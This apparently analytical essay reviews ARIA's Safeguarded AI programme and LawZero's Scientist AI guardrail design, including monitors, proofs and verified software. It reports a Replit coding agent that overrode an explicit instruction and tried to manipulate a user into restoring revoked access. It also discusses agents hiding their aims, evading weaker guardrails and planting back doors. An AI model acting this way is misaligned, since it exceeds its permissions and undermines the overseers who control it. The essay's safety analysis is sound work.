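Hatfield-Dodds thought monitoring was an excellent idea, but said it would be pointless if people really believed they had a guarantee. But the guarantee holds only if the world model is right, which is what the monitor checks. A better criticism is that the certified number no longer describes the total risk. If the world model is wrong in 1 deployment out of 100, and the monitor catches the error in time in nine cases out of ten, the error is missed in 1 deployment out of 1,000. If all of those deployments end in harm, they add ten times the 1 in 10,000 risk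 that ARIA's sample specification permits. Engineers would have to estimate the model's error rate and the monitor's detection rate by testing, the method the proof was meant to improve on.

One commenter who worked on guaranteed safe AI was comfortable with this and saw the approach as one imperfect layer of protection among several. The commenter added that "guaranteed" is the wrong word in that case.

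### Harms that nobody wrote down

None of these replies deals with a bad specification. A narrow problem helps because it has fewer harms to list, but a conservative world model can't add a harm that the specification leaves out, and a monitor that looks for errors in the model won't detect the omission. In the vaccine store, every sensor reading could agree with the model while the AI was sending the stock to the wrong clinic.

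ARIA's partial answer was to involve more people in writing specifications. It chose six sociotechnical teams. One, at the AI & Democracy Foundation, works on public deliberation about what an AI should do. Another, led by Markus Brill at the University of Warwick, studies how to combine people's conflicting views about safety. Having more people review a specification makes it more likely that somebody notices a harm it omits, but the reviewers may also want incompatible things, and a proof can't settle which of them is right.

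The sociotechnical call also suggested a way to improve ARIA's sample specification, which treated harm to one person and harm to a thousand as the same event. Regulators in fields such as nuclear power use curves that set a lower acceptable frequency for accidents that kill more people. An AI might, for example, have to keep accidents that kill anyone below one in 1,000 years, and accidents that kill 100 or more below one in a million years. These limits would improve the specification, but they only cover deaths that the world model can predict.

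Omohundro thought critics were asking the wrong question. He believed that a complex system without a proof of safety is very likely to be unsafe, and that powerful AI will find and exploit its weaknesses. That is a good reason to want proofs, especially for software under attack, but it doesn't make proofs about a hospital or a conversation easier to obtain.

Hatfield-Dodds called the whole approach "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration project. Another commenter replied that the criticism was unfair so soon after the 2024 paper, and that the projects funded by ARIA and others would serve as tests. ARIA's timetable did not require working products or real pilots until the end of 2027, and the £18m organisation that was supposed to supply the AI for them was never set up.

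## 2025: LawZero and the first design of Scientist AI

Critics of ARIA's programme doubted that anyone could formally define harm for situations that involve people. Yoshua Bengio agreed in a spring 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. He called the task essentially impossible and said that his own design does not need a formal definition. Scientist AI would take a description of harm in ordinary language and estimate how likely an action is to cause it. If the description is ambiguous, the estimate would be less certain.

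Bengio and 12 co-authors had published the design in February 2025, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. The paper is a research plan, with no equations and no experiments on a working Scientist AI.

### Why agency is treated as the danger

Bengio and colleagues argue that the danger comes from agency rather than from intelligence alone. An agent that tries to stay switched on may come into conflict with the people who control it. While it is weaker than they are, its best strategy may be to cooperate and hide its aims.

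The paper questions whether people could rely on a deal with a superintelligent agent. Two nuclear powers can keep the peace because each can destroy the other, but that protection disappears once one side is sure to win. The paper compares superintelligent agents to an invasive species, which competes with native species for the same niche. A predator is less of a threat because it needs its prey to survive.

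They think more computing power makes the problem worse, because a better planner finds more loopholes in its instructions and can do more damage with them. They want a design that becomes safer with more computing power.

Bengio and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle, under which people should establish safety first when the possible harm is extreme and its probability is unknown. They do not claim to know how likely a disaster is. The principle is a good reason to pay for research into alternatives, but it does not favour non-agentic AI over other safety work, since a funder could also use it to justify better monitoring of agents.

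Some of the evidence comes from outside the laboratory. *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Has a Plan to Make AI More Trustworthy* (Booth, 2025) recounts an incident described by the chief executive of the startup Replit. The company's coding agent ignored an explicit instruction not to edit a system file, and after engineers cut off its access, it tried to manipulate the user into restoring that access. The agent was working around a restriction to finish an ordinary task, which is worrying, but this is not evidence that it was trying to preserve itself.

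### Three pillars of agency

The paper calls the three parts of agency "pillars", and a system can have more or less of each.

An agent's affordances are the actions available to it. A person with locked-in syndrome is conscious but can't move, so they have no affordances, however intelligent they are. An AI with internet access has a great many, since even the head of a large organisation can now do the whole job remotely.

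Goal-directedness means preferring one outcome to another when all else is equal. A chess program is goal-directed because its training favours winning over losing, whereas a spam filter that only learns to estimate the probability that each message is spam has no such preference. The filter would gain one if its developers made one kind of mistake count double in training.

Intelligence covers knowledge and the ability to learn and reason.

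A self-driving car has a goal and can act, but it knows little about anything except driving, so it is unlikely to escape human control. Scientist AI would have broad intelligence, but its designers hope to build it without goals and to limit its actions to reporting probabilities. They restrict both in case one restriction fails.

Limiting a system to answering questions provides less protection than it seems to, because the system can still change the world through people who act on its answers. Most of the safety case therefore depends on training a system that has no preference about what people do with its answers.

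### How the system would answer a question

Scientist AI would use a neural network to propose many competing theories of how the world works, each describing causes and effects in ordinary or formal language. ARIA's plan calls for a single world model, which people and AI models write together and people audit.

A theory's weight depends on how well it predicts the data and how short it is. Each extra bit needed to write it down halves its starting probability. A theory that is 10 bits longer than its rival starts 1,024 (2¹⁰) times less probable, and has to give the data 1,024 times as much probability to reach the same weight.

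Much of the data is human writing, and some of it is false. Scientist AI would treat "somebody wrote that the Earth is flat" as an observation to explain. A false belief shared by the writer's group explains it better than a flat Earth does, because that also fits everything else we know about the planet. Bengio compares mainstream models to actors who imitate people, and Scientist AI to a psychologist, who can study a sociopath without acting like one.

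The second part of the system is the predictor, which the 2025 paper calls an "inference machine". Its input is a question X and a possible answer Y, and its output is the probability that Y is correct. Ideally it would calculate

P(Y | X) = Σ P(T) × P(Y | X, T),

where T is a theory, P(T) is the theory's weight after taking the evidence into account, and Σ means adding up the results for every theory. LawZero's *Research* now describes the two parts as a generator, which is free to be creative, and a neutral estimator that holds it accountable.

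Nobody can do this sum exactly, because there are too many theories and too many unstated facts. For example, it is fairly easy to estimate how likely grass is to be wet when it rains, but to work out from wet grass how likely it is that it rained, you have to consider snow, sleet, sprinklers and every other possible cause. Bengio and colleagues would train a neural network to approximate the answer. Most of the calculation would happen once, during training, so each later question would take little computation.

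The network would practise on imaginary cases generated by the world model. Bengio and colleagues compare this to learning the board game Go. Go's nine rules fit on a page of code, but playing well takes a large neural network. DeepMind's AlphaGo became better than any human by practising on games generated from the rules, which were far more varied than records of human games. Similarly, Scientist AI might need only enough real data to identify the best theories, and could then generate the rest of its training data itself.

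However, AlphaGo's programmers knew the rules of Go, whereas Scientist AI would have to learn how the world works. Bengio and colleagues admit that systems of this type have generally done worse when they had to learn the world model. Any error in a learned model would also carry over into all the practice cases.

Ordinary training can settle on one theory even when another explains the data equally well. To keep several theories under consideration, the Scientist AI proposal suggests methods such as generative flow networks, which produce candidates in proportion to a score. If one theory scores nine times as high as another, the network should produce it nine times as often.

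Bengio and colleagues say that more computing power would make the system safer. The training task has a single correct solution for each properly posed question, so a bigger network with more training should get closer to it. They contrast this with experiments in which mainstream models became more prone to deception as they got bigger.

The promise holds only in the limit. The paper compares the problem before then to that of someone who can barely see, searching for every mountain in the world with only an altimeter. Each position on the map is a theory, and its altitude is the theory's probability. The searcher can guess where mountains are likely to be, but can't be sure of having found them all without visiting every spot. A network can miss a good theory in the same way, and its output would not reveal the gap. The researchers would start the network with all the theories that human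 scientists have already proposed, so that it would at least not overlook those.

### Keeping goals out

Earlier researchers had also proposed question-answering AIs, called oracles, and had found ways they could still develop goals. An oracle rewarded for long-term accuracy could score well by making the world easier to predict. Scientist AI would instead learn from a fixed set of past data, and what happens after it answers would not affect its training. It would also keep no memory between questions, so the same question would always get the same answer.

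Even an honest prediction can influence events. If voters trust an AI that predicts the winner of an election, they may vote for whichever candidate it names, so more than one prediction could come true. One remedy is to ask the AI to predict what would happen if nobody saw its answer. A second copy of the system could then judge whether the answer is safe to release.

Questions with impossible premises are a subtler problem. The probability of Y given X is the probability of both divided by the probability of X. If X is impossible, this is zero divided by zero, so training does not favour any particular answer and a hidden goal could influence the one the system gives. Bengio and colleagues propose that the system reject such questions, along with those whose premises are very improbable and whose answers could cause harm.

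Finally, one of the theories in the world model could contain a hidden agenda. They expect this to be rare, since an agenda makes a theory longer and would probably make its predictions worse. Ten extra bits of length cut a theory's starting probability by a factor of 1,024. But they have not shown how many bits an agenda needs, and say the threat requires more research. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) later turned these informal arguments into a mathematical one.

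### The guardrail, worked through

A hypothetical example shows why it matters to keep more than one explanation. A pressure alarm has stopped a pump at a chemical plant, and the AI agent that runs the plant proposes to restart it. Scientist AI finds two explanations for the alarm:

- The sensor is faulty (weight 0.9). Restarting the pump then has a 0.01% chance of hurting someone.
- There is a real blockage (weight 0.1). Restarting the pump then has a 5% chance of hurting someone.

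The overall chance of harm is

0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.009% + 0.5% ≈ 0.51%.

If the plant's owners have set a limit of 0.1%, the guardrail blocks the restart because the risk is about five times the limit. A system that considered only the likelier explanation would estimate the risk at 0.01%, a tenth of the limit, and let the agent go ahead. About 98% of the risk comes from the less likely explanation, the blockage. The guardrail would allow the restart only if the weight given to that explanation fell below about 1.8%.

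Because of this caution, the guardrail stops a harmless action in nine cases out of ten, when the sensor really is faulty. The agent or the staff can often find out more, though. Suppose a quick test of the sensor is right 99% of the time. If the test shows a fault, the weight of the blockage drops to about 0.1% and the risk to 0.016%, so the restart can go ahead. If it shows that the sensor works, the risk rises to about 4.6%.

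The same averaging can deal with an unclear rule. For example, "Do not endanger the neighbours" might or might not cover a bad smell, and the system could assign a weight to each reading. The paper also suggests a stricter policy of blocking any action that is dangerous on at least one plausible reading. This approach to defining harm is more flexible than ARIA's, but the right reading still has to be among those the system generates.

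The predictor is only an approximation, so Bengio and colleagues would also have it estimate its own error. If its best estimate of the risk were 0.08% but the true figure could be as high as 0.13%, a cautious guardrail would block the action. This helps when the network can detect that its answer is uncertain, but much less when it has missed an explanation altogether. If it had not included a blockage among its explanations, it would have put the risk at 0.01% and allowed the restart.

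The limit also needs to be lower when there are more actions, because small risks add up. An owner who accepts a total risk of 1% over 1,000 actions needs a limit of about 0.001% per action, and the predictor has to be accurate at that level. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that society should choose the limit for each type of harm.

Bengio and colleagues planned two versions of the guardrail. The early version would be an existing language model with extra training in producing short explanations and estimating risk. The later version would be a full Scientist AI trained from scratch. Because the early version would start from a model that had learned to imitate people, it has a weaker claim to being a different kind of AI.

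### Faster science and safer superintelligence

Scientist AI could also help researchers choose experiments. The sensor test is a simple example of a good experiment, because the two explanations predict different results. Uncertainty can be measured in bits, and a coin toss has one bit. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.47 bits, which the test would reduce to about 0.06 on average. A second neural network would propose experiments expected to greatly reduce uncertainty, a guardrail would reject dangerous ones, and people would carry out or simulate the rest.

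Bengio and colleagues use this to argue that AI can accelerate science without being an agent. AI that predicts protein shapes is a strong precedent, since it has been very useful to biologists without pursuing goals of its own. But much scientific work consists of writing code, running equipment and fixing what goes wrong. If people have to do all of that, it may limit how much AI can speed up science.

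The third proposed use is to help researchers find out whether a superintelligent agent can be safe and, if so, how to build one. An untrusted agent given this job could hide a back door in its successor's code. Bengio and colleagues think an honest predictor would be a safer assistant. They say people might need a safe superintelligent agent to defend themselves against a rogue one, so their plan delays the most powerful agents but does not rule them out.

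### A nonprofit with US$30m

Bengio launched LawZero on 3 June 2025 to build the system. LawZero named five donors: the Future of Life Institute, Jaan Tallinn, Open Philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. It did not say how much each had given. Open Philanthropy had earlier been the main funder of MIRI and Russell's centre at Berkeley, so it has funded three very different alternatives to mainstream AI.

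Axios' *AI pioneer Bengio launches $30M nonprofit to rethink safety* (2025) puts the total at about US$30m and the staff at about 15. Bengio told Axios that the money should pay for about 18 months of basic research, or until roughly the end of 2026. That is about US$20m a year, which leaves plenty for computing and the many extra people he hoped to hire. But Booth notes that even ten times as much would be small compared with the roughly US$200bn that large technology companies had spent on AI the year before.

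LawZero grew out of Mila, the Montreal AI institute that Bengio founded, and Mila remains its operating partner. According to Booth, Bengio stepped down as Mila's scientific director in March to focus on the risks of AI. Bengio dates his new scientific direction to 2023, so the donations probably expanded work he would have done anyway on a smaller scale.

LawZero chose to be a nonprofit to protect its research from "market and government pressures". Nonprofit status doesn't guarantee that protection, since OpenAI also began as a nonprofit and added a for-profit arm four years later. Bengio told Booth that he had the benefit of hindsight, and that he wanted to avoid profit incentives and involve governments in running LawZero. He also told Axios that governments might help fund it, and some did in 2026. Government funding and involvement in decisions could make LawZero more accountable, but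 they are hard to reconcile with independence from government pressure.

Several of the donors belong to the effective altruism movement, whose critics say it neglects present-day problems such as bias and false answers, according to The Decoder's *Yoshua Bengio launches LawZero to develop safe AI systems*. The criticism is less convincing here than it might be elsewhere, because a system that separates what people say from what is true and reports its uncertainty should help with both problems if it works.

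LawZero (2025) announced a grant from the Gates Foundation on 25 August 2025 to develop safety benchmarks and algorithms. *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research* (Hemmadi, 2025) reports that LawZero did not disclose the size of the grant. The grant brought the total raised to more than US$35m, about US$5m more than at the launch, but other gifts may account for part of the increase. At the spending rate Bengio had described, US$5m would pay for three more months. In spring 2026 he still put the amount raised from philanthropy at about US$35m.

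This funding was not enough to train a leading model, and LawZero did not plan to train one. It planned to start from open-source models, show that the method worked, and use the results to persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for a full-size version, as Bengio explains in TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. The philanthropists were therefore funding a demonstration, and any large reduction in risk would depend on someone else spending far more.

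### Would anyone choose a tool over an agent?

Technology companies want AI that can do a whole job, but a system that only answers questions leaves most of the job to the customer. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that competition favours more autonomous AI. If a careful company sells a predictor while its rival sells a virtual employee, the rival will probably win most of the customers.

At the launch, Bengio told Booth that people do not need agents to benefit from AI. That is a reasonable argument for medical research and other work where the hard part is knowing what to try, but it is much less persuasive for a company that wants AI to pay its invoices or write its software.

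The guardrail is a better reply. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that companies were much more likely to adopt a guardrail than a replacement. They already use monitors, so LawZero would only have to offer a better one.

Bengio's longer-term reply is to build an agent after all. Once there is an honest predictor, a program can use it to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve the user's goal without breaking a safety rule, then choose on that basis. Bengio called this the next step after the guardrail and admitted that he had put too much emphasis on the non-agentic part. By proposing this, he largely concedes the point about the market, though it isn't a complete change of plan, since his launch post already mentioned designing safe agents.

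The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, doubted that such an agent would be good at practical tasks. Earlier language models knew a great deal but still struggled to use a web page. Bengio replied that the system could learn from records of what other agents did and what happened next. He expects it to be more capable than a mainstream model of the same size, because it would have to reason in explicit steps and look for causes. Wiblin asked why, in that case, companies were not already investing in it. Bengio said he had not yet published the mathematics and that companies were concentrating on small improvements to their existing methods.

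Only a direct comparison can settle the question of capability, and Bengio planned one using small models trained on the same data. Sources also disagree about how much a company would have to change. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), which calls Scientist AI the most holistic framework of its kind, says that most safe-by-design approaches depart significantly from the standard way of training leading models. Bengio says his approach can reuse everything except the training objective and the way the data is presented.

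### A few lines of code can turn a predictor into an agent

Users could turn LawZero's predictor into an agent themselves with a simple program. The program would query the predictor about every option, act on the best one, add the result to the next query, and repeat. This loop would supply the goals and memory that the predictor lacks.

Bengio and colleagues raise this danger themselves. Their technical answer is to have another copy of Scientist AI check each question and answer, and withhold any answer that is too likely to cause harm. The check would stop many careless users, but not someone who had a copy of the system and removed the check. At best, the design could prevent an AI from developing dangerous goals by accident, and people could still give it such goals deliberately.

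The loop creates a problem even for well-meaning users. A program that searches thousands of plans for the best one will tend to find plans whose risk the guardrail underestimates, because those look both effective and safe. In 2026, Bengio proposed using the same neural network to choose actions and to estimate harm. Developers could then train it not to favour actions whose estimated risk is uncertain. They can do this only if they control both the agent and the guardrail, so it does not help when a guardrail monitors another company's agent.

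### A guardrail has to keep up with the agent

According to the 2025 paper, a guardrail must be "at least as cognitively capable" as the AI it checks. Otherwise the agent might find harmful actions that the guardrail wrongly classifies as safe, much as users find prompts that get around a chatbot's restrictions. Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025) reports the same condition at LawZero's launch. A small nonprofit will find this condition hard to meet, because the standard rises whenever a company releases a better agent.

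Bengio later softened the condition slightly, telling 80,000 Hours that a guardrail may need less computing power than the agent because it specialises in predicting harm. Wiblin suggested that even a less intelligent guardrail could be useful as an independent judge. If a company uses a model to monitor a copy of itself, both may have the same faults, but a system with different training is less likely to share them. Bengio agreed and added that a monitor as capable as the agent is of little use if it might be dishonest.

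## November 2025 to late 2026: ARIA changes course

Rapid progress in mainstream AI made LawZero's task harder, because a guardrail has to keep up with the agents it checks. At ARIA, the same progress removed the reason for the programme's largest award, £18m to set up a nonprofit for the machine-learning strand. ARIA cancelled the competition for that award in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. Within six months it had also cancelled the second phase of applications, changed the programme's director and rewritten the thesis.

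### Why ARIA stopped the £18m award

Dalrymple explains the decision in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview dated 28 November. He had told Ammann and ARIA's chief technology officer (CTO) that he would probably reject every applicant. The CTO replied, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple hadn't realised that was possible so close to the deadline, but he quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive.

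Every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and METR's measurements of the software tasks that AI can complete showed the same trend. He now expected many of the skills the nonprofit was meant to develop to arrive "by default", without ARIA's money. ARIA moved the £18m to the tooling strand.

His forecast was largely right about writing proofs. In a 2025 benchmark that Ammann cites, standard language models had to write a program from a specification and prove that the program met it. They succeeded in 82% of tasks in Dafny, a programming language built for such proofs, but in only 27% in Lean, a language also used for advanced mathematics. A year later, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, a team of AI agents wrote a complete Lean proof of that theorem in a little under two weeks. The agents used a general-purpose model, so the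 work did not require a specialised one.

But the nonprofit was also supposed to help write world models and train controllers that are easy to verify. Fermat's Last Theorem is a poor test of those skills, because mathematicians had already defined every term in it, whereas nobody has a complete description of a power grid. The £18m would also have paid for an institution whose board had to put society's interests first. Better models from companies do not replace such an institution, and Dalrymple's explanation covers only the technical skills.

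### A second cancellation and a new director

Early in 2026 ARIA cancelled the second phase of applications, which was meant to use certified AI in physical systems. First-phase projects such as SAILS could finish as planned, and ARIA considered extending a few of the best. Dalrymple then became a technical advisor, and Ammann, who had worked on the programme since before it began, took over as director. The existing tooling contracts did not change.

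ARIA's reason for this second cancellation was more fundamental. The applications strand was meant to demonstrate a much safer way to offer powerful AI to customers than a general-purpose chatbot. That made sense if companies might withhold dangerous AI from the public and need a safe way to let people benefit from it. On the programme page, Ammann's team wrote that AI progress had falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". ("Dual-use" means useful for both good and harmful purposes.) A gatekeeper on one AI can't protect people from someone using an equally powerful AI that doesn't have one.

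The page cites the speed of progress as evidence that dangerous AI will be widely available. That is not quite enough, since a company can build a dangerous model and keep it private. If ARIA is right, though, it has a good reason to protect the systems that such an AI might attack. Ammann's other reason for turning to what she calls "societal resilience" was that she had come to think countries were unlikely to agree on gatekeepers in time.

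ARIA also began listing Safeguarded AI under a different research area. The programme was still under "Mathematics for Safe AI" in June 2026, but by late September ARIA had moved it to "Trust Everything, Everywhere", alongside a programme called Scaling Trust.

### What version 2 of the thesis would build

The revised thesis, published in May 2026, starts from the problem that AI agents now write software much faster than anyone can check it. Ammann wants an open-source toolkit that lets many agents write models, programs and proofs together. Existing proof software suits human users, so her team plans to redesign it around AI.

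One part is a database that accepts a change only if a proof comes with it. The vaccine store from the dispute over proofs shows why this would help. It stays between 2°C and 8°C as long as the neural network's error plus the combined effect of the weather and the door is no more than 1.5 degrees an hour. Suppose the error is 0.1 and the combined effect is 1.2. One AI agent installs a cheaper network with an error of 0.3, which brings the total to exactly 1.5. Another agent, working on a separate copy of the model, allows longer deliveries. This raises the combined effect to 1.4, so the total in its copy is also 1.5.

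Each change is safe alone, but together they add up to 1.7, and the store could reach 8.2°C. Ordinary version-control software would probably combine them without a warning, because they alter different lines of text. Ammann's database would reject the combination and identify the limit it breaks. It would check only what a change affects, so adding a fact about one store would not require rechecking the others.

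Checking speed also matters. If 1,000 agents each submit a proof every ten minutes and each check takes a minute, a single checker receives 100 proofs a minute but finishes only one. Ammann therefore wants many checks to run in parallel, close to the AI models that write the proofs. Each agent would work on its own copy of the database and share its changes later.

A flaw in the checker would be more dangerous in such a system, because AI agents that keep searching for anything the checker accepts would probably find it. Ammann's cybersecurity call therefore includes proof checkers among the software that teams could verify.

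Ammann proposes neural certificates for systems too complicated for a conventional proof, such as a power grid run by a neural network. A second neural network learns the risk score, as in the experiments of Žikelić and colleagues. The classic version, worked out by hand, is a Lyapunov function, whose value keeps falling like the energy of a swing coming to rest. The database would store each certificate with its world model, and would keep the counterexamples from failed attempts so that they can guide the next search. Version 2 contains no result for a system the size of a power grid.

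If agents write the proofs and a program checks them, people can concentrate on the specification and the assumptions behind it. Ammann wants software that shows reviewers awkward cases, so that they don't have to find every gap by reading formal text. For example, a rule might say that only approved laptops may join a company's network. The software might show reviewers the case of a laptop that was approved in the morning and lost at lunch. They would then see that the rule must also cover devices already connected.

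### The helicopter that attackers could not take over

The best precedent for this work is HACMS, DARPA's programme on verified vehicle software. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, is now ARIA's chief executive. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how professional hackers spent six weeks attacking each vehicle, with full access to its source code, and found serious weaknesses in all of them. In one attack they took over a small drone in flight and locked out its operator.

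Engineers then replaced much of the drone's software and proved that the new version would ignore any message that was malformed or lacked the right credentials. They also proved it was memory-safe, which rules out a common kind of attack that makes a program read or write data in the wrong place. The hackers had another six weeks and failed to break in.

For the next, harder test, the engineers added an unverified camera application and used seL4, a small verified operating-system core, to separate it from the flight controls. They gave the hackers complete control of the camera's side of the system. The hackers destroyed the camera application during a flight, but the drone kept flying normally. Boeing's Little Bird, a helicopter that can carry two pilots, had similar protection, and the hackers could not disrupt it either. Its safety pilot noticed no difference in how it handled.

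This is strong evidence, even though Fisher was assessing her own programme, because the hackers had a strong incentive to succeed. It also shows that engineers can protect a system without verifying all of it. However, the tests excluded physical attacks, and the researchers assumed that the hardware worked correctly. Such assumptions can be wrong. When testers examined CompCert, a verified compiler (a program that translates source code into machine code), they found bugs in a part that the proof did not cover and in the compiler's model of the hardware.

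The method also took a lot of work. The proof for seL4's 10,000 lines of code was 480,000 lines long and took 11 person-years, and the researchers spent another nine improving their tools. Fisher and colleagues advised against verifying existing programs because it is easier to write the code and the proof together.

### £20m for software that can survive an attack

Ammann's call of 20 May 2026 offered £20m to find out whether AI can make this kind of work practical on a large scale. ARIA planned to fund three to six "blue teams", at roughly £2.5m to £3.5m each, to build and verify security software. One independent "red team" would receive £2m to £3m to attack it.

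The teams work in eight-week cycles until the end of November 2027. A blue team builds and verifies something for six weeks, the red team attacks it for one week, and the blue team spends the last week studying the results and agreeing with ARIA on its next target. Short cycles let the teams attempt harder targets as AI improves.

One suggested target is an SSH server, the program that lets administrators log in to a remote computer. An attacker can send it any data, and a single bug can expose millions of machines. Another suggested target is the software that decides which devices may join a private network and removes them when they lose permission. In November 2025 Dalrymple had favoured a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which now use the internet to send data they once sent through dedicated wires. Operators could add a firewall without replacing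 their old equipment.

The red team gets one week per cycle, whereas the HACMS hackers had six, and it may have to attack three to five products at once. It can watch the blue teams at work beforehand and use AI to prepare, but a product that survives the week has passed an easier test than the HACMS drone did.

The call covers attacks that exploit faulty software. It excludes attacks that rely on badly configured systems, deceived employees, tampering by suppliers or physical eavesdropping on hardware. Ammann estimates that the attacks it covers account for 30% to 40% of the total cost of cyberattacks, so most of the losses would remain even if software had no faults.

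ARIA's figures are hard to reconcile with a £59m budget. Without the two cancelled items, its earlier calls and plans add up to about £30m. The £18m for tooling and £20m for cybersecurity bring the total to about £68m. ARIA may have awarded less than it offered, or some of the £18m may be paying for the new call.

ARIA had planned to notify the first winners by 31 July 2026 and start their projects on 1 September. In early December, ARIA still said on its programme page that it would announce them "in the coming months", while Ammann's team kept accepting applications from blue teams and reviewing them every quarter. Some teams may already be at work, but ARIA has not named any winners.

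### Claude verifies 123 libraries

If the first blue teams started on time, their first cycle ended on about 27 October. Five days earlier, Anthropic published a much larger result in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). In work with Theorem, a formal verification company, Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, packages of code that many other programs reuse.

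The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs "fuzz tests", which feed a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. Like any test, a fuzz test can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs.

Anthropic and Theorem turned each test into a claim that, for every input smaller than 64 MB, the program finishes normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Claude wrote the proofs, and the small trusted core of Rocq, a proof-checking system, verified them. This was a clever way around the hardest part of verification, writing the specification, because the existing tests already contained most of it. The proofs also covered the compiled machine code, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

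The work took a few weeks and covered 239 tests, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries* (2026) reports that Claude wrote about 180 million lines of proof. That is 375 times the length of the seL4 proof. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzz tests had missed, including one in libexpat, a library for reading XML files, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

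The comparison with seL4 makes Claude's work look stronger than it is. The seL4 proof shows that the code does what its specification requires, whereas these proofs mostly show that a program does not crash. An image library could meet that standard and still produce the wrong image. In one case, Claude went further and proved that compression code in the Linux kernel follows the published standard.

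The proofs also depend on a simplified computer that has a fixed amount of memory, runs one task at a time and uses RISC-V, a chip design much less common in PCs and servers than x86. The proofs cover only the parts of each library that the tests reach. Some programs passed only after Claude changed their code, and it could not find proofs for others. Anthropic is publishing many of the proofs, along with the specifications Claude could not prove, so that outsiders can check the work.

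Other companies soon removed some of these limits. On 30 October, Leip (2026) reported a proof for a complete x86 program running on Linux in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*. On 10 November, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) reported in *AlphaProof Code* that AI agents at Google DeepMind had proved security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. One is forward secrecy, which means someone who steals today's encryption keys can't use them to read yesterday's messages. The proofs apply to the unmodified code and establish far more than that Signal doesn't crash.

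### What public money can still add

In 2024 ARIA had left verified software out of its applications call because others already saw it as possible and valuable. The results of autumn 2026 suggest that this decision was right. The trend towards cheaper verification was also visible when ARIA reversed the decision. Ten days after ARIA announced the change, Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that AI would make formal verification cheap enough for much more software. Funding more proofs of ordinary programs would now achieve little that wouldn't happen anyway.

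Companies have not made good specifications as easy to produce as proofs. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that the main difficulty is now deciding what to prove and how to model the system. Their employer sells this kind of expertise, but the Signal project supports their claim. The project's 6.5 million lines of proof depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the machine, which users have to trust. ARIA's tools for reviewing specifications and its rule that teams must publish them address this problem, which becomes more urgent as proofs get easier to produce.

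Independent attacks would also be useful, because people mean many different things by "formally verified". In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) thinks AI has already made verification mainstream but is still not reassured when somebody calls a system formally verified. A hospital or a water company would learn more from a public report on what the red team tried and what it broke than from the label.

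Somebody also has to install the software, and *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* names organisational inertia as an obstacle that AI may not remove for some time. ARIA plans to introduce its teams to infrastructure operators and will judge projects partly on whether their software is likely to reach users. A public body may be better placed to do this than an AI company, since operators of old equipment are often unattractive customers.

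If ARIA has achieved something that would not have happened without it, that is probably its theory work on systems that involve physics and chance. The companies' proofs cover software, whose rules people can write down exactly, but not unpredictable events in the physical world, such as a delivery driver leaving a door open. However, ARIA has cancelled the applications phase that would have tested this theory in real operations.

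### Good management or the end of the bet?

| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Show that powerful AI can do valuable work under mathematical guarantees | Let fleets of AI agents produce verified software, controllers and models |
| Expected safety benefit | Countries and companies agree to use powerful AI only behind gatekeepers | Critical systems become harder to attack, and people can check more of what AI produces |
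| Source of the AI | Specialised systems from a new UK nonprofit | Mainstream models |
| First applications | Physical systems such as grids and supply chains | Security software, with physical systems later |
| Value sought from an application | Billions of pounds | Hundreds of millions of pounds a year |
| Main test | An organisation uses a certified AI in its real operations | Verified software survives a red team and people adopt it |

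Cancelling the £18m award was good management. ARIA would otherwise have founded an institution to build skills that companies were about to develop with far more money. It acted before it had awarded the money, kept its contracts with existing teams and published its reasons. ARIA designed its programmes to allow such changes. Many funders would have found it easier to choose a recipient and go ahead.

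The programme no longer backs a different kind of AI. In the 2024 design, a proof would have covered what an AI did while it ran a grid. In version 2, the proof usually covers a program written by an AI, which can be any mainstream agent. The proof does not limit what else that agent does. Ammann still hopes to certify AI controllers for physical systems and may open another applications call in 2027, but the programme ends that December.

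ARIA's relationship with AI companies has also changed. In 2024 it wanted to keep its machine-learning methods secret, but Dalrymple now hopes the companies will use its open-source toolkit to train their next models. He argues that a model can't easily cheat on a task that requires a proof, because the proof has to cover every case, not just those in a test. If this training succeeds, mainstream models would become better at formal reasoning and so better at using ARIA's tools.

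Version 2 therefore depends on mainstream AI remaining fairly well behaved, because a hostile AI could still leave an important rule out of a specification it helped write. Ammann acknowledges that the programme's progress depends partly on how aligned and reliable the models are. She leaves open whether to assume that they will "remain reasonably steerable through 2030".

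## 2026: the formal safety argument for Scientist AI

Unlike ARIA, LawZero kept its original approach. In July 2026 it published the mathematical argument that the 2025 design had lacked, in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Bengio wrote the paper with 15 co-authors, most of them at LawZero, and they thank ARIA, among others, for support.

The paper is about one danger, that a network trained to predict might develop its own goal and distort its answers to achieve it. Bengio's team argues that this is very unlikely if the training data and method meet certain conditions. They give proofs and informal arguments but no experiments.

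### Keeping "someone wrote X" apart from "X is true"

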